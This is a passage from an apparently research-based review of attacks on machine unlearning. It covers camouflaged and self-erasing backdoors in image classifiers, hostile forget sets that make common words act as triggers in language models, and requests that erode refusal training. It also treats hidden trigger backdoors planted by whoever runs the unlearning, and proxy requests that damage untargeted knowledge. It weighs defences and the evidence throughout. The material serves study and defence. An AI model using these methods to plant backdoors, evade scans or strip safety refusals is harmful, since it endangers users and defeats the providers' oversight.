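| None yet | 27.7 | 26.5 | 28.3 | 27.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 88.2 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
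| Boundary unlearning | 94.2 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Bad teacher | 84.1 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 47.6 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Random labels | 60.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |

Fisher forgetting, which estimates how much each weight matters to the data and adjusts the weights accordingly, left the strongest backdoor on three of the four datasets. It changed accuracy on the retained data by less than a point, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong. Boundary unlearning, which shifts the model's decision boundaries to remove a class, left the strongest backdoor on the fourth dataset, the digits, and the second strongest on two of the others. It did more visible damage, lowering accuracy on FashionMNIST by 21 points. The "bad teacher" method trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set and a competent one elsewhere. Some of the models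 were poor to begin with, and the one for STL-10 classified only about 40% of retained images correctly.

Arazzi and colleagues claim a large improvement over the earlier attack, from 45% to 83% on a ResNet. The comparison looks unfair because their figures for the earlier attack on that network, 23% before deletion and 45% after, come from Liu and colleagues' results with 0.5% poison. Arazzi and colleagues used ten times that poison budget.

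They did not test retraining from scratch, but there is reason to think it would blunt the attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the request removes the records that suppress the poison. Here, the records that suppress it are the triggered images from outside the target class, and they stay in the training set while the request removes clean images. Retraining would therefore still pair the trigger with conflicting labels. The attack seems to depend on an update that removes the influence of more than the listed records, as approximate methods often do. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) returns to removable camouflage, and trains the trigger and the camouflage together while every image keeps its correct label.

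### Deleting the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion requests to remove a backdoor after using it. In the voting example, suppose the attacker had planted the eight "dog" records without camouflage. The model's answer is "dog", by 8 votes to 5. After exploiting the wrong answer, the attacker asks the provider to delete four of the eight records, and the answer returns to "cat", by 5 votes to 4.

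Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, design a trigger to work well before the deletion and badly after it. They simulate both the poisoning and the later unlearning on a substitute model and adjust the trigger accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 98.4% of inputs before the deletion. After the provider unlearned 250 of the poisoned images, it worked on 25.1% with one approximate method and 4.4% with another. Triggers tuned for the second method started at 97.3% and fell to 12.9% and 0.1%.

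These 250 images were only a tenth of the poison, since the attacker had altered 5% of the 50,000 training images. In the voting example, deleting one of the eight "dog" records would leave a majority of 7 to 5 and the same result. Retraining without the 250 images would likewise leave about 4.5% of the training set poisoned. In tests by Song and colleagues, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with 3% poison and 98% with 5%, so a retrained model would probably keep the backdoor almost intact. The erasure works only because the approximate update changes the model much more than deleting the 250 images would.

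The attack leaves several traces, although Song and colleagues say that their method thoroughly erases them. About 2,250 poisoned images remain in the training data, and the next model trained on them would probably have the backdoor again. A provider that saved the old weights could still examine the old model. The deletion also lowered accuracy from 94.3% to about 90% with the first unlearning method and 83% with the second, a suspiciously large drop for removing 0.5% of the data. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor, not designed for removal, also fell from 98.5% to 46% with the first method and 17.6% with the second, so the special design accounts for only part of the effect.

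The claim to be first also needs some care, because *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (2023) had already dealt with erasing backdoors remotely in federated learning. In that setting an attacker may not need the update to overshoot. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) used planted backdoors to test whether a server had removed a client's contribution. After the server unlearned the client that had planted one, the trigger worked about as rarely as in a model retrained without that client. The test was meant to show that unlearning worked, but a malicious client could withdraw its data to erase its own backdoor in the same way.

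### Planting and deleting from one client

*BadFU* (2025) applies the camouflage attack to federated learning. One client trains on poison and camouflage along with its normal data, then asks for the camouflage to be removed from the shared model. The client's gradients contain one part that builds the backdoor and another that suppresses it, and the request cancels only the second. The server never sees the client's images, so it can't inspect the poison or the camouflage.

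*BadFU* argues that honest requests from other clients will not activate the backdoor by accident, because they touch neither part. This isn't quite true in the voting example, where the vote would be 7 to 8 and the answer would become "dog" if honest users deleted four of the five clean records. Such an accident would take several honest deletions close to the same target. It is less likely with a backdoor, since honest users' records don't contain the trigger.

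### Weak unlearning as an accidental defence

A camouflage attack succeeds only if unlearning works, and approximate unlearning may not work. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether practical unlearning methods can remove poison that a provider has already identified. They found the methods failed across several types of poisoning, and concluded that these methods currently offer "limited benefit over retraining".

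This is bad news for a provider that wants to clean up a poisoned model, but it may also hinder the camouflage attack, because an update that can't remove the influence of poison may not remove the influence of camouflage either. The second point is an inference, since Pawelczyk and colleagues studied the removal of poison, not camouflage. It is in some tension with a prediction in *Hidden Poison*, which shares three authors with the later work. Di and colleagues expected their attack to succeed against any approximate method with a proven guarantee, since such a method must come close to retraining. That reasoning is sound, but most methods that are practical for large networks have no such guarantee.

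The only direct test is inconclusive. Di and colleagues tried their attack against amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts recorded weight changes, and both parts of the attack worked in two of five runs. But the models in this experiment were 72% to 77% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a clean model, so the attack was far from hidden.

Other results suggest that the answer depends on the method and the poison. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, finds that their success at removing poison varies widely with the type and setting of the attack. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers a provider that has found only some of the poison. Retraining without the known part removed 40.7% of the poison's effect, while an approximate method built for the purpose removed 93.7%. That method deliberately generalises from a sample of the poison to the rest, much as the updates in *Injection, Attack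 and Erasure* do by overshooting. A provider that uses such a method to repair its models may therefore make it easier for an attacker to erase a backdoor with a small request.

### How much data the attacker needs

In *Hidden Poison*, the smallest amount of poison that worked on a neural network was 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. It was used to cause one wrong answer and succeeded in only one run out of six. The backdoors of Arazzi and Song took about 5%. These are small numbers of images for CIFAR-10, but 1% of a billion scraped images is ten million. However, the percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure. In the voting example, the attack depends on how many clean records lie near the target, however large the rest of the training set is. A target with few similar records, such as an obscure person, might therefore need far less poison than these percentages imply. The experiments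 with image classifiers don't settle this, because they used small datasets with hundreds or thousands of examples of every class.

### What backdoor scans find

A scan before the deletion has little evidence of the attack to detect. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning* reports that advanced detectors struggled to flag its model while the camouflage was in place. Two methods for finding poisoned training images also failed to stop the attack planted by Liu and colleagues, which still had a high success rate.

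Arazzi and colleagues tested three training-stage defences. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign inputs of every kind to one class. It never flagged the true target class, which they attribute to the trigger's presence in more than one class. Cognitive Distillation, a filter for contaminated images, caught some of the poison but left the attack's final success rate at 83% to 89%. I-BAU searches for small changes to which the model is too sensitive and trains the model to remove that sensitivity, without trying to identify a trigger or target class. It reduced the trigger's success rate after unlearning from about 90% to between 57% and 71%.

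Once the camouflage is gone, a detector should have about the same chance of finding the backdoor as any other backdoor, but the provider would have to repeat the scan after each deletion. If the attacker plans to erase the backdoor instead, the provider has to scan before the deletion or use saved weights. Neither scan would help much against the attack in *Hidden Poison*, which has no trigger to find and only causes a wrong answer on one image that the provider has probably never seen.

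## What can a hostile request do to a language model?

Most of the attacks described so far rely on tiny changes to pixels, which have no equivalent in text. Language models have a different weakness because they make a prediction at every word, rather than one per record as an image classifier does, and unlearning usually penalises all of those predictions. A request to forget a novelist can therefore also penalise the ordinary words around her name, and an attacker can choose those words.

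### Every word in a forget text counts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$\ell(w; x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Gradient ascent raises this whole sum, and nothing in the sum marks the tokens that carry the information to be removed.

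*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to forget a book called *Watermelon on the Moon*, with the forget text "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Six of its eleven words, "The author of" and "was born in", would fit into any writer's biography. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) classes such words, punctuation and sentence patterns as structural, and names, dates and rare identifiers as forget-specific. A model that had never seen the text would still produce the structural words in similar sentences. Penalising them doesn't help remove the knowledge, and it can damage the model's general command of language.

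Structural words also act as context for the words being unlearned. When gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Watermelon" after "The author of", those three words are the only cue for when to lower it. Later in the text, it lowers the probability of "born", which is closely related to "author", and nothing in the loss ties that change to the title alone. Ren and colleagues argue that common words therefore become part of the unlearning signal, a cue that makes the model respond as if it didn't know the answer.

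A signal of this kind can spoil answers on other subjects. If a user asks in a single prompt who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon* and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail on both questions, although it can still locate the tower when asked about it separately. This suggests that the model has learned to recognise the forget data and respond with ignorance, rather than that unlearning has erased the book. In earlier work that Ren and colleagues cite, further training on unrelated text brought the "forgotten" knowledge back, which also supports this explanation.

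### Forgetting as an accidental backdoor

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe this behaviour as a backdoor that the provider installs by accident. The comparison is easiest to follow for RMU, the method that disturbs the model's internal representation of the forget set. Let $z_w(x)$ be the list of numbers by which the model represents text $x$ at one of its layers, and $z_{\text{old}}(x)$ the same list before unlearning. RMU minimises

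$$\alpha_F \operatorname*{avg}_{x \in F} \| z_w(x) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha_R \operatorname*{avg}_{x \in R} \| z_w(x) - z_{\text{old}}(x) \|^2,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha_F$ and $\alpha_R$ balance the two terms. The first term pairs the tokens of the forget set with a meaningless representation, much as a backdoor attacker pairs a trigger with a wrong label. When one of those tokens turns up in a normal question, it pulls the model's internal state towards noise, and the answer suffers. Dang and colleagues find that a single such token can be enough, even if the user had no intention of attacking the model.

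They also estimate the size of the disturbance. Assume that a forget-set token shifts the representation of a normal question by small random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. To a first approximation, the model's output then shifts by random noise with covariance

$$\sigma^2 J^{\top} J,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the representation. If the output is twice as sensitive to the representation, the typical error is twice as large. Their proposed repair follows from this. During unlearning, the provider adds a little random noise to the representations of the retained texts, so the model learns to give the same output despite small shifts. Dang and colleagues report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust without weakening the forgetting.

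The theory is less well supported for methods like negative preference optimisation, which act on output probabilities rather than internal representations. Dang and colleagues connect the two kinds of method by showing that adding noise to a forget text's representation raises the expected loss on that text, if the loss curves upwards near the current representation. This doesn't show the reverse, that raising the loss acts like adding noise, so they rely on an experimental check for that.

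Their definition of robustness concerns questions that contain a forget-set token by chance. A rare name seldom appears in an unrelated question, so honest requests should cause few failures on such questions. An attacker can make these failures frequent by getting the model to treat everyday words as signals to forget.

### Turning harmless words into signals

In the attack Ren and colleagues study, the attacker supplies the forget texts but can't see the model's weights or choose the unlearning method. The texts cover a subject the provider would accept, but they contain common, harmless words more often than normal. The attacker wants the model to work well in the provider's tests but fail when users type those words.

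An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model keeps an ignorance score for every word and answers "I don't know" when the scores of the words in a question add up to more than 0.5. Unlearning a question adds 0.1 to the score of each word in it. Training on the retain set afterwards subtracts 0.1 each time a word occurs there, down to a minimum of zero. An honest request contains ten questions about a novelist. Her name occurs in all ten, so its score reaches 1.0, as intended. A common word occurs in three of them and in three retained questions, so its score ends at zero. If an attacker puts the common word in all ten, its score ends at $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. This is above 0.5, so the model answers "I don't know" to every question that contains the word, while other questions are unaffected.

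Ren and colleagues tested the attack on LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion, mainly on TOFU's invented authors. They measured usefulness as the percentage of the correct answer that the model reproduced in order, averaged over questions about the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts. To unlearn the data, the provider used gradient difference, NPO or training to answer "I don't know". The table gives the scores on questions that contain the harmless words, after the provider unlearned 10% of the data. The last column shows them with the remedy described below.

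| Model | Unlearning method | Honest request | Hostile request | Hostile request, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Gradient difference | 68.3 | 16.0 | 68.4 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 73.2 | 21.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA | "I don't know" | 49.6 | 16.4 | 59.6 |
| Mistral | Gradient difference | 40.5 | 5.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral | NPO | 55.6 | 1.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral | "I don't know" | 43.7 | 19.2 | 37.3 |

On questions without the harmless words, the hostile request changed the score by at most five points, and in five of the six cases the score went up. A provider that tested the model with ordinary benchmark questions would see nothing unusual. NPO's slower updates gave some protection in a short run. LLaMA's score with NPO fell from 74.1 to 55.2 when the provider unlearned 5% of the data, and from 73.2 to 21.7 when it unlearned 10%. Ren and colleagues suggest that unlearning 10% did more damage because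 it took more steps.

In this experiment, even honest requests lowered LLaMA's score by 19 to 43 points, from 92.6 on the same questions before any unlearning. But they did little to turn the common words into signals, since adding those words to a question afterward lowered the score by about six points at most. The attack therefore doesn't work only because the loss covers every token. It also depends on a word being so much more common in the forget set that the retain set can't compensate.

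Updating only a small part of the model didn't prevent the damage either. Providers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA and gradient difference, the hostile request lowered the score on questions with the harmless words from 73.7 to 9.3. The model still reproduced 35.4% of the answers it was supposed to forget, so when the harmless words were present, it had lost far more of its ordinary knowledge than of the targeted knowledge.

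Retraining from scratch would avoid this damage, as it does with other crafted records that were never in the training set, but retraining a large language model is usually too expensive.

### Teaching the model where forgetting should stop

The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose, scope-aware unlearning, does not try to find the suspicious words. It adds a third kind of training example, made by joining a question from the forget set to one from the retain set, and trains the model to answer the retained one correctly. If $L_U(w)$ is the provider's usual unlearning objective, including any retain term, the new one is

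$$L_U(w) + \lambda \operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y) \in R,\; z \in F} \ell(w; z \oplus x, y),$$

where $z \oplus x$ is the forget-set question followed by the retained question, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Without this term, the model can do well by responding with ignorance whenever a signal is present. With it, the model has to answer the normal part of a prompt in spite of the signal. The provider doesn't need to know which words the attacker chose, because the forget-set questions bring those words into the new examples.

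The remedy worked very well on LLaMA. Usefulness returned to the level seen after an honest request with gradient difference and NPO, and ended up higher with "I don't know" training. On Mistral, the remedy recovered about half of the usefulness lost to the hostile request under gradient difference, a third under NPO and three quarters under "I don't know" training. Ren and colleagues say the method preserves ordinary usefulness. This is mostly true, but Mistral with NPO scored 43.8 on questions without the harmless words when the remedy was used, compared with 58.4 without it. LLaMA with gradient difference also forgot less thoroughly with the remedy, reproducing 20% of the targeted answers instead of 1%.

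Two defences borrowed from research on data poisoning did worse. The first assumes that tampered texts look unusual and removes the forget texts on which the model has the highest loss. It raised the score under attack, averaged over the three unlearning methods, from about 18 to 34 on LLaMA and from 9 to 18 on Mistral. The altered texts read naturally, so the filter had little to distinguish them by. The second defence trains the model further on clean data after unlearning. It restored LLaMA's score to 54, but the model also recovered much of what it was supposed to forget, reproducing 34% of the targeted answers.

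These experiments cover two fairly small models, and the attacker wrote the whole forget set. Ren and colleagues limit their claims to unlearning by fine-tuning, which further trains the existing weights.

Ordinary tests may miss a lot of damage from unlearning, even when nobody is attacking. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko et al. (2025) generated questions to find where unlearned models fail, both close to the forgotten subject and further from it. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. Because the method searches for failures, ordinary users wouldn't see the same failure rate. The result suggests that a provider has to search for damage, and in the harmless-word attack it would also have to guess which words to try.

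### Newer methods choose which words to forget

More recent unlearning methods try to penalise only the words that matter. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion multiply each token's forgetting loss by a weight between 0 and 1 that the model learns during unlearning. They measure how strongly forgetting token $i$ conflicts with keeping everything else by

$$\kappa_i = \min_{w} \Big[ L_R(w) - L_R^{*} + \ell_F^{\,i}(w) - \ell_F^{\min} \Big].$$

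Here $\ell_F^{\,i}$ is the forgetting loss on that token, and $L_R^{*}$ and $\ell_F^{\min}$ are the lowest values the two losses can reach. If a model can forget the token and still do as well as possible on the retain set, $\kappa_i$ is close to zero and the token is forget-specific. A structural word has a high $\kappa_i$ because a model that avoids it gets worse at ordinary text.

Calculating $\kappa_i$ directly would require optimising the whole model once per token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a small scorer during unlearning, which takes the model's internal representation of each token as input. They prove that the ideal version of their objective selects only forget-specific tokens if the two kinds of token separate cleanly by conflict. They report that their method balances forgetting and retaining better than methods that treat all tokens alike, both on TOFU and on RWKU, a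 benchmark about real people.

This should reduce accidental damage from honest requests, but it may not defend against hostile ones, for two reasons. First, the weights control which words the model is penalised for producing, but a harmless word with zero weight is still part of the context when the model is penalised for the novelist's name a few words later, so it could still become a signal. Second, the method measures conflict against the retain set, so a word that rarely occurs there may look safe to forget. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary retain losses, which can't fully protect common words unless the retained texts contain them.

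Li and colleagues propose a more direct protection, in which requesters can only name a subject, so an attacker cannot adjust how often any word occurs. They call unlearning requests "a security-critical interface" when the user supplies the forget set, and cite the harmless-word attack as one reason. Under their design, an attacker can still choose the subject, which is all that a proxy request needs. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies proxy requests, says that earlier attacks need either preparation before unlearning or a comparison of the model before and after it. The harmless-word attack needs neither, since the attacker only writes the request.

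### Losing the habit of refusing

Hostile unlearning requests can damage a model's general habits in the same way as its use of common words. Developers train language models to refuse harmful instructions, such as requests for help with malware. Song and colleagues found that hostile unlearning requests can make a model lose this habit. Their attacker can only query the model and doesn't know which unlearning method the provider uses.

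The harmfulness score is the share of harmful instructions that got a response another language model judged unsafe. For a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, the score rose 11-fold on average across four unlearning methods and two sets of instructions. It rose from 7.3% to an average of 51% on one set and from 2.8% to an average of 42% on the other. The model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and fluency.

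The absolute figures are more informative than the multiples, which depend heavily on the starting score. For Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, Song and colleagues report an increase of up to 193.5 times, from 0.4% to 77.4%, but the final figure is not much higher than LLaMA's worst result of 67%. When the provider used gradient ascent on Phi, about half of the "unsafe" responses were gibberish.

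A hostile request can still do harm when a provider unlearns it together with honest ones. When Song and colleagues mixed in ten honest records for every hostile one, the harmfulness scores rose by an average of 6.2 times. Content filters did not reliably stop hostile requests.

They also tested GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI had no unlearning service, so they used its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The harmfulness score rose from 7.7% to as much as 17.0%, or 2.21-fold. This increase was smaller than for the open models. Song and colleagues think this is because OpenAI applies further safeguards when the model answers and lets customers change only a few training settings. They reported the problem to OpenAI. The result shows that training of this kind can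 weaken refusals in a commercial model, but fine-tuning affects only the customer's own version, so the result isn't evidence that an outsider could do this to the model everyone else uses.

This attack is easier for a provider to notice than the harmless-word attack. Developers already have standard sets of harmful instructions, and a jump from 7% to 51% would be obvious to anyone who tested the updated model on them before release. Repairing the model is harder. Song and colleagues point out that repeating the safety training takes a lot of computation, while privacy requests are often urgent, so a provider may be tempted to release the model first.

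As a defence, they trained a small text classifier to recognise hostile requests before unlearning starts. On average, it caught 92.7% of the hostile records across five test sets aimed at LLaMA. It missed around 10% of the disguised records. It caught more than 97% of the records aimed at GPT-4o, and unlearning the ones it missed raised the harmfulness score only from 7.7% to 8.7%. Misses could still add up over time, because in other tests a series of small hostile requests did increasing damage.

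Song and colleagues do not report the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of honest records it would wrongly reject, so it is hard to say whether a provider could use it. If a provider received 100 hostile records and 10,000 honest ones, and the false-positive rate were 1%, the classifier would stop about 93 hostile records and reject 100 honest ones, whose senders may have a legal right to erasure. The real rate could be higher or lower. Many of the harmless texts in the classifier's training data were summaries from Wikipedia, and actual erasure requests might look quite different.

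The models in the experiments by Ren, Song and their colleagues all date from 2024. The 2026 attack on reasoning models described earlier targeted models closer to current systems, but these also had at most 8 billion parameters. How much damage a hostile request would do to a recent frontier model is unknown.

### When the operator is the attacker

In all of these attacks, a provider carries out a dishonest request in good faith. In *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is instead whoever runs the unlearning, and the request may be honest. Li and colleagues list this work under malicious abuse of unlearning requests, although the attacker doesn't send a request.

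The attacker has white-box access and full control of the training. They want a model that passes the usual checks for forgetting but gives the forgotten answers when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Let $P$ be a set of forget-set questions with the trigger added, paired with their correct answers. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}}(w; F) + \gamma\, L_{\text{retain}}(w; R \cup P),$$

where $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The first term makes the model fail on the plain questions, as honest unlearning would. The second protects its ordinary knowledge and also its answers to the questions with the trigger. These goals conflict, because a question with the trigger is almost the same text as the question without it.

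Shang and colleagues found that the attack's success depends largely on the attention sink, a property of the model's architecture. Standard language models give certain positions in a text a disproportionate share of their attention, regardless of what the words there mean, and a trigger that benefits from this has much more influence on the answer. With such a trigger, the attack worked against both NPO and RMU. They tested it on two benchmarks, MUSE, which covers text such as novels, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Without the trigger, the attacked models behaved much like models unlearned without the attack.

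The danger is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or modify. Someone could take such a model, claim to have removed its dangerous knowledge or a publisher's books, and release it with a hidden backdoor that restores the material. Checking the incoming requests wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with them. Users of the model, or the publisher, would need to look for the backdoor or get the model from someone they trust.

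## Can a valid request damage knowledge nobody asked to remove?

Like attacks that select genuine training records, a proxy request contains only true material, but its sender need not have contributed any training data. The provider correctly makes the model forget the requested subject, but the model also gets worse at a subject the request never mentions. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* attributes the damage to superposition, in which a network stores different things in overlapping parts of its internal representation.

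### More features than dimensions

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of numbers. The list has a fixed length, called the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers describe what the list represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible lists. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a large language model probably needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far this applied to real networks.

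A network can store two features in even a single dimension, as $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads the first feature from the positive part of $h$ and the second from the negative part. If $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 0$, then $h = 2$ and both readings are right. If $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, then $h = 1$, and the network wrongly reads 1 and 0. The scheme works well as long as the two features rarely occur together.

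Overlap matters for unlearning because a change along one direction also has a component along the others. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, such as $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.9, 0.436)$. If unlearning moves the representation by 1 along $a$, its projection on $b$ moves by

$$1 \times (a \cdot b) = 0.9.$$

If the directions were at right angles, the projection on $b$ would not move at all.

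Several such changes can add up, altering the target more than the entities in the request. Suppose the provider removes two entities whose directions lie in the same plane as the target's, one on each side, each with a cosine of 0.9 to it. The cosine between the two is then $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$. Moving by 1 along each direction shifts the projection on each requested entity by $1 + 0.62 = 1.62$ and the projection on the target by $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$.

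Unlearning changes the weights, however, not the representation directly. If a layer multiplies the representation $h$ by its weights, the gradient of the loss on one fact is $\delta h^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For two facts, the dot product of these gradients is

$$(h \cdot h')\,(\delta \cdot \delta').$$

As in gradient matching, this product estimates how much an ascent step on one fact raises the loss on the other. It is large only if the representations overlap and the two facts also require similar changes in the output. High overlap between two entities therefore makes damage possible but not certain.

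An overlap this large also doesn't prove superposition. In toy models, features settle into nearly perpendicular directions, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which is far from a cosine of 0.9. Germany and France may overlap because both are countries, and a model would then represent them that way even if it had dimensions to spare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as requiring both overlap and a decoder that can read each feature back. An attacker can use the overlap to predict damage whether or not it meets that definition. The cause of the overlap could matter for larger models, which might separate entities better if it came from a shortage of dimensions but not if it came from shared properties.

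### Does overlap cause the damage?

The best evidence that it can comes from a controlled experiment without an attacker. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let articles about biology change only a small group of weights. They varied the length of that part, so the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then unlearned biology from each model with three methods.

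Under two of the three methods, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with no separation, for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the loss was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. The models had 254 million parameters, and the experiment tested whole subjects, so it doesn't show that an attacker could find two individual entities for which forgetting either one damages knowledge of the other.

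### The proxy experiments

The attacker in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge* wants to damage the model's knowledge of a target entity and can choose from a large pool of other entities that the provider will agree to remove. They compare the model's representation of the target with those of the entities in the pool, then request the removal of entities that overlap strongly with the target. Two entities count as overlapping if the similarity of their representations, after a statistical correction, reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.

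The provider ran either LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. The pool contained up to 100,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets covered general facts, medical terms and words connected with social groups. The experimenters asked the models what each entity is, which category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A larger Qwen model graded every answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

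Averaged over all settings, the score fell by 0.331 for the targets and by 0.082 for unrelated entities. Requests of the same size for randomly chosen entities lowered the target score by only 0.052. The table breaks these averages down by model.

| Model | Request | Fall for requested entities | Fall for targets | Fall for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Proxy | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.097 |
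| LLaMA | Random | Not given | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen | Proxy | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.068 |
| Qwen | Random | Not given | 0.062 | 0.050 |

The targets lost more than the requested entities did in 8 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and method. The example with two requested entities shows how a side effect can be larger than the intended effect.

The damaged LLaMA model often gave fluent answers about the wrong thing. It described the military as a first-person shooter game and Australia as a science-fiction film from 2008. For Germany, the model just repeated one word. These are selected examples from single runs.

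A reviewer would have trouble spotting many of these requests. For medical terms and social groups, the names of targets and requested entities shared almost no letter sequences. Names in the general-facts domain overlapped more, averaging 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of those pairs might look suspicious.

The provider can't solve the problem by unlearning more gently. In a test on LLaMA that used gradient ascent and words about social groups, one pass over the request lowered the score by 0.066 for the targets and 0.033 for the requested entities. Eight passes lowered the scores by 0.855 and 0.800. The two scores fell together throughout, so a setting that spared the targets also failed to carry out the request.

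### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can't read the provider's weights can measure the overlap on a substitute model instead. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, requests chosen using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lowered the targets by 0.22 on average, nearly as much as the 0.24 achieved with the attacked model's own weights. Requests chosen using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen lowered them by an average of 0.12.

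Random requests alone lowered Qwen's targets by 0.06, so the smaller substitute added only about 0.06. All three models also belong to one family. An attacker can get another model from the same family as an openly released model, but there may be none for a closed commercial model, and no test used a substitute from a different family.

### What the random requests don't show

The comparison with random requests is the main evidence that overlap, rather than the size of the request, explains the damage. However, it matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. The paper acknowledges this limit, which matters because going from one pass to eight can raise the damage from 0.066 to 0.855 for the same request. A random request that the model had forgotten more thoroughly might also have done much more harm.

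The random requests seem to have hardly changed LLaMA. They lowered its score on unrelated knowledge by 0.005, compared with 0.097 for the proxy requests. The paper attributes the loss of unrelated knowledge to the unlearning methods, but the same methods caused almost no loss when the request was random. This may be because entities chosen for their overlap with the same target also overlap with one another. Their gradients would then add up to a large update, while those of random entities would partly cancel. A fairer control would keep unlearning the random entities until the model's scores on them had fallen as far as its scores on the proxies.

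The targets may also have been easier to damage than the unrelated entities. They came from different datasets and started with higher scores, and on LLaMA even random requests damaged them more.

The attack looks least selective for general facts on LLaMA with gradient ascent. The score for unrelated entities fell from 0.760 to 0.588, and the model's average loss on its own earlier answers about them rose to 30.7 per token. Giving equal probability to each of LLaMA's roughly 128,000 tokens would produce a loss of about 11.8. A few badly broken answers can raise this average, but a provider that tested unrelated questions would have a good chance of noticing the damage.

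Even so, performance on the targets fell more than performance on unrelated entities in all 12 combinations, usually by a wide margin. The experiments support the claim that someone who can freely choose what a model forgets can direct much of the damage at a chosen subject. They provide weaker evidence about how much of that damage comes from overlap alone.

### Who could ask for these entities?

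The attacker can choose freely only because the provider will remove almost anything in a random sample of Wikidata. Real removal rights are much narrower. Article 17 of the GDPR covers a person's own data, so nobody can use it to have a town or another person removed. A publisher can ask for its own works to be removed. An attacker who needed a particular set of entities removed would have to recruit the people and companies entitled to make those requests, or find a provider that doesn't check whether requesters are entitled to make them.

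A smaller pool limits the choice of targets more than the damage to each one. With a pool of 10,000 entities, the attacker found at least one overlapping entity for 63 of the social-group targets and 273 of the medical ones, compared with 86 and 1,069 with a pool of 100,000. Requesting removal of one entity per target lowered LLaMA's scores on social groups by 0.117, and requesting removal of sixteen lowered them by 0.417. More requests made little difference on Qwen, where scores fell by between 0.117 and 0.133 once the attacker used eight or more.

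A person entitled to one removal could therefore do some harm if their name happened to overlap with a useful target, but they would have little choice of target. Because the attack needs only a name, the provider would have to check who is entitled to request each entity's removal.

### Repairing the model in two steps

The proposed defence carries out every valid request and tries to limit the damage. The provider first lists the entities it wants to protect. Before unlearning, it measures how much these overlap with the entities it has been asked to remove, and marks the protected ones at risk.

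After unlearning, the provider trains the model further to restore the marked entities. Let $L_V$ be the loss on correct answers about them, and let $L_F$ and $L_R$ be the losses on the requested entities and on a set of unrelated ones. The training minimises

$$\lambda_V L_V(w) - \lambda_F L_F(w) + \lambda_R L_R(w) + \lambda_A A(w),$$

where the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The second term keeps up the forgetting, and $A$ penalises any remaining overlap between a marked entity and the requested ones.

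A restoring step can still bring back what the provider has just removed. To limit this, the provider subtracts the part of the restoring gradient $g_V$ that would also lower the loss on the requested entities. With $g_F$ for the gradient of $L_F$, it uses

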